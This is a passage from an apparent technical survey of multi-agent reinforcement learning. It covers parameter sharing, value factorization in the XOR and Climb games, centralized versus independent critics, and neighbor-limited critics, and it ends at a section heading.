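Sharing one network can make training completely independent of team size if the agents barely affect each other. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues could therefore run the same two PPO policies, one for ordinary buildings and one for buildings with double the electricity demand, in districts of up to 1,000 buildings. They assume that each building acts on its own state, that its actions don't affect any other building's state, and that the district's costs and consumption are sums over the buildings.

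Let λ be the extra price that each policy takes as an input, and c the limit on the district's average consumption. A district of N buildings then maximizes

Σᵢ [Vᵢ − λ(Cᵢ − c/N)],

where Vᵢ is building i's average reward (its energy cost with a minus sign) and Cᵢ its average consumption. For a given λ, each term involves only one building, so the district does best if each building maximizes its own term. If the grid price is p, the building simply behaves as if it were p + λ. All buildings of one type therefore face the same problem, and one policy trained on a single building can solve it for all of them.

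The buildings still need to communicate after training, because they agree on λ by averaging it with their neighbors while they run. In a district of seven buildings, the cost was only 0.09% higher than with a central controller that set one λ from the total consumption. Without the averaging, the two buildings with high demand pushed their λ to the maximum, and the district stayed under its limit only by postponing demand indefinitely. With 1,000 buildings, the researchers measured running time and whether the values of λ agreed, but they compared costs only with seven.

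Sharing a policy also works better here because the limit applies to average consumption. If it applied at every moment, the buildings would need to take turns drawing power. A shared policy has no good way to arrange this, because identical buildings with identical readings would tend to draw power at the same time.

### When two agents must choose differently

Fu and colleagues reduce this difficulty to the XOR game, in which two agents each choose action 1 or 2, and the team earns 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. The game has the same structure as the example of a crossing that exactly one robot should enter. If the agents choose action 1 with probabilities p and q, the expected reward is therefore again p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

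Suppose two agents each choose action 1 or 2, and they receive a reward of 1 if their choices differ and 0 otherwise. If they share a policy that isn't given an agent number, both receive the same input, so both choose action 1 with the same probability p. Their expected reward is then 2p(1 − p), which is at most 0.5. With separate policies, one agent can always choose action 1 and the other action 2, which gives an expected reward of 1.

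Fu and colleagues also prove that separate policies can learn this by policy gradient. The slope of the reward is 1 − 2q for the first agent and 1 − 2p for the second. With steps of size 0.1, every update multiplies the difference p − q by 1.2 and brings the average of p and q 20% closer to one half. Agents that start at 60% and 59% are at about 98% and 2% after 25 updates. Identical policies start with a difference of zero, and multiplying zero by 1.2 doesn't help. (Two separate policies that happened to start out equal would need the noise in their samples to push them apart.)

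The loss from identical policies grows quickly with team size. In the version for n agents, each has n actions, and the team earns 1 only if all agents choose different actions. The best shared policy chooses uniformly at random and succeeds with probability n!/nⁿ, which is 9.4% for four agents and 0.04% for ten.

Sharing a network is less of a problem in most tasks because agents observe different things. Two robots on opposite sides of a shelf can run the same network and still act differently. The problem arises when their observations are identical or mirror images.

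### A factored value function in the same game

Fu and colleagues conclude that no value factorization method satisfying IGM, such as VDN, QMIX or QPLEX, can represent the XOR game's payoffs, whether or not the agents share a utility network. An exact fit would have to give both (1, 2) and (2, 1) the highest value. But if agent 1 has a higher utility for action 1, (2, 1) cannot be among the best joint actions, and if both agents are indifferent, all four joint actions must be equally good.

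However, a function that gets the values wrong can still lead to the right choice. Suppose the training data contain all four joint actions equally often. The least-squares fits are then as follows:

| Fit | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (2, 2) | Squared error | Agents' choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True payoffs | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | – |
| Sum of utilities | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | Tie |
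| Monotonic, agents prefer different actions | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | (1, 2), earning 1 |
| Monotonic, both prefer action 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | (1, 1), earning 0 |

Monotonicity alone therefore allows a good and a bad solution with the same error. QMIX's usual mixing network is more restricted, which helps here. Its weights are not negative and the slope of its ELU function never falls as the input rises. So when one agent switches to its preferred action, Q_tot must rise at least as much if the partner has already switched as if it hasn't. The bad fit breaks this rule, since the first switch adds 2/3 and the second adds nothing. If both agents prefer the same action, the best this mixer can do is predict 1/2 everywhere, with an error of 1. Its best overall fit makes the agents choose different actions and earn the full reward.

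That solution requires the agents' utilities to differ. If they share a utility network that doesn't take an agent number as input, both agents always rank the actions the same way, so they choose the same action and earn 0.

Fu and colleagues' experiments also suggest that misrepresenting the payoffs is less serious than it sounds. VDN, QMIX and QPLEX never reached zero error on uniform data, but with ordinary exploration, where the agents mostly repeat their current best joint action, all three learned a value near 1 for one of the two optimal pairs of actions.

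QMIX and QPLEX did badly in Bridge, a longer version of the game. Two agents start at opposite ends of a bridge too narrow for them to pass each other, and each has to reach the other's starting point. One must step aside, and both receive a penalty at every step until they arrive. Averaged over three seeds, PPO scored the optimal −0.48 both with separate networks and with a shared network that receives agent numbers. Without the numbers it scored −0.64, since the agents could settle who steps aside only by acting randomly. QMIX scored −1.18 and QPLEX −1.48. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the limits of factorization, but factored methods normally share their utility network too, so pushing the agents to act alike may also have lowered the scores.

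### Agent numbers and conflicting updates

The simplest way to let agents that share a network behave differently is to include each agent's number in the input. A large network can in principle compute a different policy for each number, but in practice the number has a weak effect. Kim and Sung (2023), in *Parameter Sharing with Network Pruning for Scalable Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain that it only adds a fixed shift to the first hidden layer. Every later weight is the same for all agents.

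*HyperMARL* (Tessera, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) varies the number of agents in two games, each with n agents and n actions. In the first, an agent earns 1 for an action that nobody else chose and 1/k if k agents chose it. In the second, the agents earn 1 only if they all choose the same action, and less the further they are from agreement. Each game lasts ten rounds, and agents see everyone's previous choices. The table lists average rewards over ten seeds after training with a simple policy-gradient method. For comparison, we calculated what uniformly random choices would earn.

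| Game | Policies | 2 agents | 4 agents | 8 agents | 16 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose differently | Separate | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| | Shared | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| | Shared, with agent number | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| | Random choices | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Choose the same | Separate | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| | Shared | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
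| | Shared, with agent number | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| | Random choices | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

In the first game, shared policies without agent numbers earned 1/n, the reward when every agent takes the same action. With 16 agents, separate policies learned almost nothing and did no better than chance in either game. They beat the shared policy at that size only because it collapsed onto one action. Adding agent numbers helped the shared policy in the first game but still left it well below chance.

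Tessera and colleagues trace this to conflicting gradients. When two agents with similar observations need different actions, an update that helps one tends to undo the other's. They tested this by removing the observations and giving the shared policy only the agent's number. The policy then did better in the first game at every team size tested, and the gradients no longer conflicted. Most tasks, however, need observations.

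Their solution is a hypernetwork, the same device that produces QMIX's mixing weights. It takes an agent's identity and outputs the weights of that agent's policy, which then processes the observation. All agents train the same hypernetwork, but their policies can differ in every layer. In a task where four agents must each collect a different piece of food, the hypernetwork matched separate networks, while ordinary sharing performed poorly. On SMAX, where similar behavior works well, it ended up performing about as well as ordinary sharing. In a small team, the hypernetwork has more parameters than separate networks would, but the number barely grows as agents are added. An ordinary shared network enlarged to the same number of parameters still did worse in the food task.

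### Sharing part of a network

Separate networks solve the similarity problem completely but give up the pooled data. As a compromise, agents can share a network only with similar agents. Kim and Sung note that the best-known version groups the agents before the main training and never regroups them, so a bad grouping is permanent. *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead periodically measures how much the agents differ during training and regroups them. Either way, each additional group needs another network and leaves less data for the others.

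Kim and Sung's method keeps one network but switches off a different random set of neurons for each agent. Two agents with the same observation can then act differently, and they still learn from each other because their subnetworks overlap. This adds no trainable weights, but the designer has to choose how many neurons to remove. Later methods learn which individual weights each agent should use. For a layer with d inputs and d outputs, that takes d² mask values per agent, the same as the number of weights in a separate layer.

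Kim, Oh and Kim (2026), in *Prism*, reduce this to d numbers per agent. They write the layer's weight matrix as

W = U diag(s) Vᵀ,

where U and V are matrices that all agents share and s is a list of d strengths. Each agent learns a mask that weakens or removes some of these strengths. With d = 64 and 27 agents, one such layer needs about 10,000 numbers, compared with 115,000 for a shared layer with a mask on every weight. In a test with 1,024 agents, the masks made up 15% of the total model size in Prism, 32% with Kim and Sung's method and 99.9% with a mask on every weight.

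Prism's comparisons also show when different kinds of agent need separate networks. Full sharing beat separate networks in foraging and SMACv2, where Kim and colleagues used QMIX. SMACv2 teams contain different kinds of unit, but all of them do well by attacking the nearest enemy together. Separate networks beat full sharing on simulated robots, where the researchers used MATD3, a relative of MADDPG. Each agent controls different joints of one body, but all agents receive the same observation, so a shared network without agent IDs as input must send the same command to the front and hind legs. The success of sharing thus depends more on whether agents need to behave differently than on whether they are different kinds of agent. Prism was competitive in both cases, but it has extra settings to tune, and Kim and colleagues have not tested it with PPO.

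The same choice arises in teams of language models, where each separate copy may have billions of parameters. *Beyond Monolithic Architectures* (2026) uses one model for five roles, such as planning and searching, distinguished only by their instructions. *UnityMAS-O* (2026) lets users choose between one model for all roles, one per group and one per role. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) reports that small models can collapse onto one "safe" action. To let the agents differ, it gives each one a private adapter, a small set of trainable weights on top of a shared, frozen model. Each adapter learns only from its own agent's decisions.

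### Choosing in sequence

Agents can also avoid clashes by choosing one after another. In an autoregressive policy, each agent sees the actions that earlier agents have just chosen:

π(a₁, a₂) = π(a₁) × π(a₂ | a₁).

In the XOR game, agent 1 can toss a coin and agent 2 can pick the other action. They can share a network even without agent numbers, because agent 2's input now includes agent 1's choice. This also solves the problem of the two guards with separate coins, since the second guard can follow the first.

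An autoregressive policy can represent any joint distribution over actions. In the four-agent game where all agents must choose different actions, 24 of the 256 joint actions earn the reward. Fu and colleagues found that separate policies always settled on one of the 24, while the autoregressive policy learned to use them all. The autoregressive policy's output doesn't grow with the number of joint actions, because each agent still chooses among its own four actions.

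However, the agents must communicate at every step, so execution is no longer decentralized. In a team of 27, the last agent must also wait for the other 26. Fu and colleagues add that training converges more slowly, especially with many agents.

In Fu and colleagues' experiments, the benefit of sequential choices was mostly more varied behavior. On a StarCraft map with two marines and one enemy, the marines learned to stand still and fire in turns. The enemy kept turning toward whichever marine had just fired and never reached either. None of their other policy-gradient versions found this tactic, but Yu and colleagues' MAPPO also wins every battle on that map. In football, Fu and colleagues added sequential choices to HAPPO, a version of PPO that updates agents one at a time. This did about as well as plain HAPPO or better in five of six scenarios, but win rates in three of them varied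 by around 40 percentage points between seeds, so those differences mean little.

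## What is lost when agents learn without a joint action-value function?

An agent in IPPO learns values from its own history, with no input for what its teammates see or do. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove how an agent's own action-value function relates to the joint one:

Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) = average of Q(**h**, **a**), given hᵢ and aᵢ.

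The average covers everything the teammates may have observed and may do, weighted by probability. IPPO learns V instead of Q, but its updates average over the teammates in the same way. Most difficulties of independent learning come from this average.

### The environment seems to change

Suppose robots A and B reach a crossing at the same time, with B coming from the side. Moving forward is worth 1 to the team if B waits and −1 if B also moves. A joint action-value function has a separate value for each case. A's own function has only one value for moving forward, which should be 0.6 if B waits 80% of the time but −0.4 if B waits 30% of the time. A's best action therefore changes with B's policy, even though the crossing works the same way.

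B is learning from A in the same way, so each can keep adapting to behavior the other has already changed. If both usually advance, both learn to wait after collisions. Each then finds the crossing free and learns to advance again. PPO's clipping slows this cycle, which probably helps explain why IPPO does better than independent Q-learning.

A joint action-value function removes only part of this non-stationarity. It gives each joint action at the current step its own value, but those values assume that all agents follow their current policies afterward. Lyu and colleagues point out that any critic becomes partly outdated when those policies change.

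A replay buffer makes the problem worse for an independent learner. Suppose A filled its buffer when B waited 80% of the time, and B now waits 30% of the time. A's estimated value for moving forward stays positive until new records make up 60% of the buffer, which takes 600,000 steps if the buffer holds a million. A smaller buffer shortens the delay but discards more experience. A critic that takes B's action as input, as MADDPG's does, avoids this problem.

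### Whose action earned the reward?

A shared reward also makes it hard for an agent to tell what its own action contributed. Suppose one of an agent's two actions is better for the team by 1 point, and each teammate's behavior adds independent noise with a variance of 1 to the reward. In a team of n agents, the agent has to try each action about 8(n − 1) times to measure the difference with a standard error of 0.5, which is 8 times with one teammate, 208 with 26 and 792 with 99. The experience needed in this example grows linearly with the size of the team.

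Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, studied how this noise affects policy updates. Their main theorem is easy to misread as a result about independent learners. It compares two policy gradients, one with a joint critic and one with a critic for the agent's own actions, and assumes that both critics are exact. The joint critic's gradient is the noisier of the two, by at most

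(n − 1)(εB)² / (1 − γ²),

where ε is the largest advantage that any agent's action can have, and B limits how strongly a single action can change the policy's parameters.

The extra noise comes from the other agents' actions. Suppose 27 agents each toss a coin to decide whether to add or subtract 1 point. The joint value then has a variance of 27, and one agent's action accounts for only 1 of that. An exact critic for that agent's own actions averages out the other 26. But an independent learner has to estimate that average from noisy rewards, so the noise affects the training of its critic.

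A joint critic offers another way to remove the noise. COMA, the actor-critic method that did poorly in the maintenance tasks with 100 agents, subtracts a baseline from the joint value. The baseline is the average value over the agent's own possible actions, with its teammates' actions held fixed. In the coin-toss example, the other 26 contributions appear in both the joint value and the baseline, so they cancel and leave only the agent's own point. Kuba and colleagues prove a bound on COMA's extra variance that no longer includes the number of agents. The extra variance is at most (εᵢB)² / (1 − γ²), where εᵢ is the largest advantage of the agent's own actions.

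IPPO and MAPPO cannot make this comparison because their critics do not take actions as input. Even with a critic that does, the cancellation is only as accurate as the critic's estimates.

COMA's baseline can also be improved. In an example from the same paper, an agent chooses among three actions with probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10% and values of 2, 1 and 100. COMA subtracts the probability-weighted average of these values, 11.7. Kuba and colleagues derive a baseline that gives more weight to rare actions, because these change the policy most when they occur. In this example it is about 43.7, which lowers the variance from 1,015 to 673. When they added this baseline to a version of multi-agent PPO with a joint critic, the variation in gradient size on the StarCraft map 3s_vs_5z fell by two-thirds.

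### The Climb Game

Averaging over teammates can also make agents avoid the best joint action. The standard example is the Climb Game, which Claus and Boutilier introduced in 1998. Two agents each choose A, B or C, and both receive the reward in the corresponding cell:

| Agent 1 ↓, agent 2 → | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| B | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 6 | 5 |

If both agents start by choosing at random, agent 1's average reward is −6.3 for A, −7.7 for B and 3.7 for C. Agent 2's averages are −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7. Both therefore shift toward C, although (A, A) is the best joint action. Once agent 1 settles on C, agent 2 does better with B, which earns 6 instead of 5. Agent 1 can then switch to B as well, raising the reward to 7. The agents are then stuck at (B, B), because an agent that tries A alone lowers the reward from 7 to −30.

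This problem is called relative overgeneralization, and it arises because the partner's exploration makes A look bad. Suppose agent 2 already prefers A but takes a uniformly random action with probability ε. Agent 1's average reward is 11 − 17.3ε for A and 3.7ε for C, so C looks better when ε is above 52%. QMIX starts with ε at 100%, and agents that explore this much can learn to avoid A before ε falls enough for A to have the higher average.

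In *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026) trained nine algorithms on 25 rounds of this game, with 30 random seeds each. Perfect play earns 275. Two central controllers, which choose the joint action as a single decision, consistently reached 275. Two actor-critic methods that draw each agent's action separately usually earned 175, the return from playing (B, B) every round. MAPPO also missed the optimum, and IPPO performed about the same. VDN earned at most 150.

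QMIX reached 275 only in a few unusual runs. The best of these gave (A, A) a value of 11.1. It gave each of the five joint actions that include B a value of −9.5, close to their true average of −9.4, and gave the other three values between 1.6 and 1.7, close to their true average of 1.7. The mixing network therefore distinguished the best joint action and gave the others roughly their group's average, which is enough to play well. Most runs did not find this solution, so learning a factored joint action-value function did not reliably prevent poor play.

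### Measuring the loss in maintenance planning

A matrix game can show that a problem exists, but not how much it reduces performance in a realistic task. To measure the reduction, Bhustali and colleagues built maintenance tasks small enough for a central planner to solve almost optimally. In the tests with up to 100 agents, Leroy and colleagues could compare learned policies only with expert rules.

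The main system has four components, each with its own agent. A component is undamaged, badly damaged or failed, and its agent can do nothing, inspect it or repair it. Repairs cost between 30 and 90, and inspections between 3 and 8. Sending out a crew adds a fixed cost of 4. At every step, the team also incurs a penalty of 750 times the probability that the system has failed. The researchers varied how many components the system needs to function, from one to all four.

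Each agent receives only the probabilities of its own component's three conditions. The central planner, SARSOP, receives these probabilities for all four components and uses the exact rules for how components deteriorate. Each algorithm had ten runs. The algorithms with replay buffers trained for 2.5 million steps, and the PPO methods trained for 20 million. All the decentralized methods shared networks between agents and gave the networks each agent's number as an input.

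The "price of decentralization" is the percentage by which a method's cost exceeds the planner's. The table shows it for each method's best run, calculated from the published costs. DDQN and JAC are the central controllers. IACC has separate actors and a critic that receives information about all components, while each critic in IAC receives information about only one.

| Method | Components each policy sees | Value function in training | All 4 needed | 3 needed | 2 needed | 1 needed |
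|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | All | Joint Q | 0.4% | 2.9% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| JAC | All | V, all components | 0.3% | 2.6% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| DCMAC | All | V, all components | 0.3% | 2.4% | 4.2% | 6.8% |
| IACC | Own | V, all components | 0.2% | 2.2% | 5.6% | 6.3% |
| MAPPO | Own | V, all components | 0.1% | 2.1% | 6.8% | 7.4% |
| QMIX | Own | Factored Q | 0.0% | 1.7% | 4.1% | 12.5% |
| VDN | Own | Factored Q | −0.1% | 1.8% | 7.5% | 15.4% |
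| IAC | Own | V, own component | 1.2% | 2.8% | 5.8% | 14.9% |
| IPPO | Own | V, own component | 0.2% | 2.2% | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| Mean, DCMAC to IPPO | | | 0.3% | 2.2% | 5.6% | 10.3% |

The average loss rises from 0.3% when every component must work to 10.3% when any one is enough. Even the best decentralized method, IACC, loses 6.3% in the second case. (VDN's −0.1% is within the measurement error.)

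Redundancy makes coordination harder because at least one agent has to make a repair, but not every agent does. Suppose two components have failed, and each has its own agent. Repairing the first costs 10, repairing the second costs 12, and leaving the system broken costs 100. If the system needs only one component, the best joint action is to repair only the first. But averaged over the other agent's two actions, repairing gains the first agent 40 and the second agent 38, so both repair, at a total cost of 22. These average gains are the same in a system that needs both components, where repairing both is correct, so an agent that learns only the average gains cannot tell the two systems apart.

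Bhustali and colleagues prove that VDN makes both agents repair in such a game. For QMIX, they show only that a monotonic mix cannot fit the costs exactly. A monotonic function could still give "repair only the first" the highest value, but if all four joint actions are equally common in the data, that function fits the costs much worse than one that makes both agents repair.

### What the 10.3% includes

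The loss from decentralization combines the effects of restricted information and imperfect learning. DCMAC helps separate the two. Its policies see all four components when they act, so in principle they could reproduce the central planner's choices exactly. Its 6.8% loss with full redundancy must therefore come from learning. DCMAC's best run maintained only the second component, while the planner maintained the first two. JAC, a full central controller, sometimes reached the same inferior plan, and four of its ten runs had about the same cost as DCMAC's.

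The experiment cannot separate the two causes for methods in which each agent observes only its own component. IACC's best policy shows that such agents can coordinate to some extent without communicating. Agents 1 and 2 each repaired their component every five steps, at staggered times, although neither could observe the time and neither ever inspected its component.

The two central controllers are a more useful comparison than the planner alone because they also have to learn. When three or four components must work, the decentralized methods cost slightly less on average than either controller, so their small losses to the planner in those cases are no evidence that decentralization hurts. When only one or two must work, the best controller costs almost 5 units less, which supports the explanation based on redundancy.

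The percentages also overstate how quickly the loss grows as redundancy increases, because the near-optimal cost of running the system falls from 748 when all four components must work to 50 when one is enough. In cost units, the average loss is 2.0 when all four are needed, 6.6 when three are, 7.8 when two are and 5.2 when one is.

The study does not isolate the value of a joint action-value function either, because it groups QMIX, which learns one, with the decentralized methods. QMIX had the smallest loss of the seven when two components were enough, but with full redundancy it lost more than IPPO, which has no joint function.

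A typical run did worse than these best runs. With full redundancy, the average loss over ten runs was 10.7% for IACC, 13.1% for IPPO, 15.8% for MAPPO and 20.2% for QMIX. IAC was the least reliable, with two runs that cost more than four times as much as the planner's policy. Bhustali and colleagues suspect that poor experience filled its replay buffer. IACC uses a buffer of the same size and had no such failures, so a critic with team-wide information may make old data less harmful.

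The planner's own result is also uncertain, because after 48 hours it had not proved its policies optimal. For the most redundant system, its policy had a cost of 50, and the planner had shown only that no policy could have a cost below about 44. If 44 were attainable, the average loss would be about 27% instead of 10.3%.

Experiments with four agents also cannot show how the loss grows with team size. Redundancy had the same effect with two and three components, but the planner could not handle larger systems. Expert rules are a poor substitute for the planner as a baseline. With full redundancy, the best rule cost 39% more than the planner, so every decentralized method would have looked successful by comparison.

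### Does a centralized critic repair this?

Lyu and colleagues prove that when agents have separate policies, a centralized critic based on everyone's histories gives each agent the same expected policy gradient as a critic based only on that agent's own history. This holds if both critics are exact and the data come from the current policies.

An agent's policy cannot depend on what its teammates see or do, so training averages over their observations and actions whether the critic is independent or centralized. An independent critic does this averaging while it learns its values. A centralized critic distinguishes between teammates' different observations and actions, but the policy update then averages over them.

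In the Climb Game, an exact joint critic contains the whole reward table, including the 11. When both agents choose at random, each joint action comes up in one-ninth of the rounds, so the update gives agent 1's action A a total weight of (11 − 30 + 0)/9 = −2.1, B −2.6 and C 1.2. It therefore favors C, as it does with an independent critic. In 50 runs of each method, agents with either kind of critic ended at (C, C), where they earned even less than the 7 per round common in Bhustali and colleagues' experiment.

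(C, C) is not an equilibrium, because agent 2 could gain a point by switching to B. A likely explanation is that the policies had become so close to deterministic that agent 2 hardly ever tried B.

### The centralized critic's gradient is noisier

Lyu and colleagues also prove that, with exact critics, the gradient from a centralized critic varies at least as much as the gradient from an independent one. They illustrate this with a breakfast game in which agent 1 picks cereal or pickles and agent 2 picks milk or vodka. Cereal with milk earns 3, pickles with vodka earn 1, and the other combinations earn nothing.

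If agent 2 chooses at random, an independent critic always values cereal at 1.5. A centralized critic values it at 3 when agent 2 has picked milk and at 0 when agent 2 has picked vodka. The average is the same, but the centralized critic makes agent 1's updates vary with agent 2's choices. Kuba and colleagues' theorem bounds this extra variance.

In most of the experiments, the two kinds of critic performed about equally well, but the extra noise was visible in some tasks. When two agents had to catch a moving target together, enlarging the grid from 6×6 to 12×12 hurt the centralized critic more. Another example is Dec-Tiger, where a tiger waits behind one of two doors. Two agents can listen for it, and each hears the correct side 85% of the time. The reward is −2 for each step of listening, 20 for opening the safe door together, −50 for opening the tiger's door together, and −100 for opening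 different doors.

With the centralized critic, the agents learned to open an agreed door immediately, without listening, and did worse than agents with independent critics. Opening a door immediately earns −15 on average. If each agent instead listens twice and then follows its own observations, the team earns −16.175, because the agents too often open different doors. Listening is useful only if the agents can rely on each other afterward, and Lyu and colleagues attribute the unreliable policies to the noisier updates.

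These theorems assume exact critics, but in practice critics have to be learned, and a centralized critic is often easier to train. The value of cereal with milk is always 3, while an independent critic has to relearn its average whenever the partner's policy changes. Lyu and colleagues therefore describe the choice between centralized and independent critics as a trade-off between errors in the critic and noise in the policy's updates.

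MAPPO also differs from the methods in the theorems by using its critic as a baseline to subtract from observed rewards. A V that receives more information can predict more of the luck in those rewards, such as which cards the players hold, so less of that luck affects the update. This may be why IPPO did worse than MAPPO in larger games of Hanabi.

### Critics that see only the state

Many centralized critics take only the state as input, which is shorter than the agents' combined histories. Lyu and colleagues prove that relying on the state alone can bias the gradient, so that it points in the wrong direction even on average. The state describes the environment but leaves out what the agents have found out about it.

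Suppose the agents in Dec-Tiger normally listen twice and then open the more promising door. If both have heard the tiger on the left twice, they are 99.9% sure where it is and can expect 19.93 from opening the other door. Listening once more first would still be worth about 18. A state-only critic values listening at −18.175, wherever the tiger is and whatever the agents have heard, because it mixes this history with all the others that can occur in the same state, including those in which the agents are about to open different doors.

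The earlier paper *A Deeper Understanding of State-Based Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2022) shows that the bias disappears when each agent's policy uses only its latest observation and the state fully determines that observation. SMAC nearly meets these conditions because each unit sees everything within a fixed range and distant units seldom affect what it should do. State-only critics did best on most of the SMAC maps that Lyu and colleagues tested with COMA. Good results on SMAC are weak evidence of how these critics would perform on tasks in which agents must gather information and remember it.

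The bias can help by accident. In a box-pushing task, two agents earned 100 for moving a heavy box to a distant target and 10 for moving it to a nearer one. Agents trained with history-based critics, centralized or not, learned to move it to the nearer target, while those trained with a state-only critic learned to reach the distant one. In a recycling task that also required two agents to work together, no type of critic led to cooperation.

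A critic that takes both the state and the histories avoids the bias. In theory it has the noisiest gradient, but its values are often easier to learn, and Lyu and colleagues recommend it as the default for an unfamiliar task. MAPPO worked well on SMAC with a similar critic input, which combined the state with the agent's own observation.

### FACMAC's reply

Peng and colleagues accept that a centralized critic alone does not necessarily improve coordination, but argue that how an algorithm computes the gradient also matters. With deterministic actors, FACMAC's use of current actions keeps teammates' exploration out of the policy update and so removes one cause of relative overgeneralization. This is compatible with Lyu and colleagues' theorem, because the theorem concerns stochastic policies whose updates average over teammates' sampled actions.

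Unlike the continuous matrix game, however, the Climb Game has no path of rising reward for the agents to follow together. Suppose both agents have given up on C, and they choose A with probabilities p and q and otherwise B. Their expected reward is

J = 78pq − 37p − 37q + 7.

The first agent's slope is 78q − 37, which is positive only if its partner already chooses A more than 47% of the time. The same holds for the second agent. If both start below that level, even following the exact gradient for both policies together leads them to (B, B).

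A central controller can escape (B, B) because it assigns a probability to each joint action, so it can make (A, A) more likely without also making (A, B) and (B, A) more likely. Agents that sample their actions independently cannot do this while they are still switching from B to A, whichever critic trains them.

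## Can a critic see less than the whole team and still help?

A robot about to enter a crossing has to account for the robot coming from the side, but can mostly ignore one three aisles away. IPPO's critic receives neither robot's observation, while a full joint critic receives both and has to learn which one matters. Designs between these extremes either drop distant teammates from the input or compress information about the whole team into a smaller input.

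### Critics that see only the nearest agents

Jensen and Goppelsroeder's MADDPG-K changes only the critics' input in MADDPG. Each critic receives the observations and actions of its own agent and the k nearest other agents, ordered by distance. The algorithm finds the nearest agents when it collects a step and stores the list with that step in the replay buffer. With k = 2 and 321 numbers per agent, as on 27m_vs_30m, a critic's input falls from 8,667 numbers to 963.

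The cost of all the critics per update is proportional to

n × b × [k(o + a)h + lh²],

which is MADDPG's formula with k in place of n inside the brackets. It grows linearly with the number of agents if the observation size o stays fixed. A quadratic cost remains, because finding the neighbors takes n(n − 1)/2 distances at every environment step. That is 351 distances for 27 agents and about 500,000 for 1,000. Each distance needs only a few arithmetic operations, though, and better search methods could bring the total down to about n log n.

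Jensen and Goppelsroeder tested MADDPG-K on Spread, with one landmark for each agent to cover. They kept k at 2 neighbors and ran each method ten times with three, five, seven and nine agents. With three agents, two neighbors are all the other agents, and MADDPG-K did about as well as MADDPG. With five, it learned faster and reached a higher reward. Its lead shrank with seven and nine agents, but it never fell behind. Jensen and Goppelsroeder expect MADDPG to win in larger teams, where two neighbors leave out too much, but they measured reward only up to nine agents. In a second task, where agents hide their target from an adversary, the two methods did not differ significantly at any team size.

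The three-agent result suggests that always putting the closest teammate first in the input adds little by itself, because the two critics there receive the same information and only the order differs.

The critics may also have lost less information than it seems. Xu, Bollig and colleagues (2025), in *Centralized Permutation Equivariant Policy for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that agents in this family of tasks often observe everyone's position and velocity. An agent's critic can then still get the positions of distant agents from that agent's own observation, and mainly loses their actions. These observations also get longer as the team grows, so the size of the critic's input is not constant.

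### Neighbors on a railway

Straight-line distance can be a poor guide to which agents matter to each other. Two robots on opposite sides of a long shelf are close together but may not meet for many steps. *Improving the Efficiency and Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Deekshith and colleagues, 2024) instead groups agents by track layout in Flatland, a railway simulator in which each agent is a train that has to reach its destination on time. Two trains count as neighbors if they are on connected rails with no junction between them, and a group usually has fewer than three trains.

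Local-critic PPO estimates a state value for each train from its group's observations. It trains the values so that their sum predicts the whole group's reward, which gives a train a reason to wait for a neighbor. Groups change as the trains move, and values computed for different groups before and after a step would not be comparable. The algorithm therefore evaluates the new observations with the old group and uses that result in the target.

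In principle, the critic's computation grows with n times the group size instead of n². But in the experiments, the network took in all observations and used a mask to block those from outside the group. The experiments therefore tested the effect of restricting information but did not measure the saving in computation.

With 10, 20 and 30 trains, local-critic PPO got more trains to their destinations than IPPO did, and IPPO got more there than MAPPO, which learned nothing useful as the number of trains rose. MAPPO's critic took all the trains' observations as input, which came to 30 × 606 = 18,180 numbers with 30 trains. But Zhang and colleagues also trained it on the sum of all trains' rewards, while IPPO used each train's own reward. The noise in that sum could explain MAPPO's failure just as well as the long input does.

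The local critic usually led to slightly more deadlocks (two trains entering a single track from opposite ends) than IPPO did. When policies trained with 20 trains had to control 30, an average of 18% of trains arrived with local-critic PPO, 11% with IPPO and 2% with MAPPO. The standard deviations for the first two were 9 and 14 percentage points, so their order is uncertain. A conventional planner with full information beat all three learning methods on every measure, but it took longer to compute with many trains. As the number of trains grew from 10 to 30, its computing time rose from 75 to 862 milliseconds, while that of the learned policies rose from 75 to 269.

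### When distant agents can safely be ignored

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Networked Systems* (2020) gives a condition under which a local critic is nearly as good as a full one. The agents form a network, and each directly affects only the agents it is linked to. An action's effects can spread from link to link, but if they fade quickly enough, an agent's action-value function hardly depends on agents more than κ links away. The paper proves that, under this condition, an actor-critic algorithm with critics truncated at κ links learns a nearly optimal local policy.

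If the combined influence of everyone outside the neighborhood halves with each extra link, widening the critic's view from one link to six cuts the largest possible error by a factor of 32. But the algorithm stores a table with one entry for every combination of states and actions in the neighborhood, so a wider view needs a much larger table, though its size doesn't depend on the size of the team. If each agent has ten states and five actions, each one multiplies the number of entries by 50. On a square grid, an agent and everyone within one link make five agents, which requires 312.5 million entries. Within two links there are 13 agents, which requires about 10²² entries. A neural network could replace the table, but the proof does not cover that case.

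However, influence does not always fade with distance. Zhang and colleagues note that a single deadlock can quickly paralyze a whole railway. In the maintenance tasks with up to 100 agents, whether one failed component matters depends on how many others have failed, wherever they are. A critic that sees only a few neighbors cannot determine whether the failure matters.

### Replacing the team with its average action

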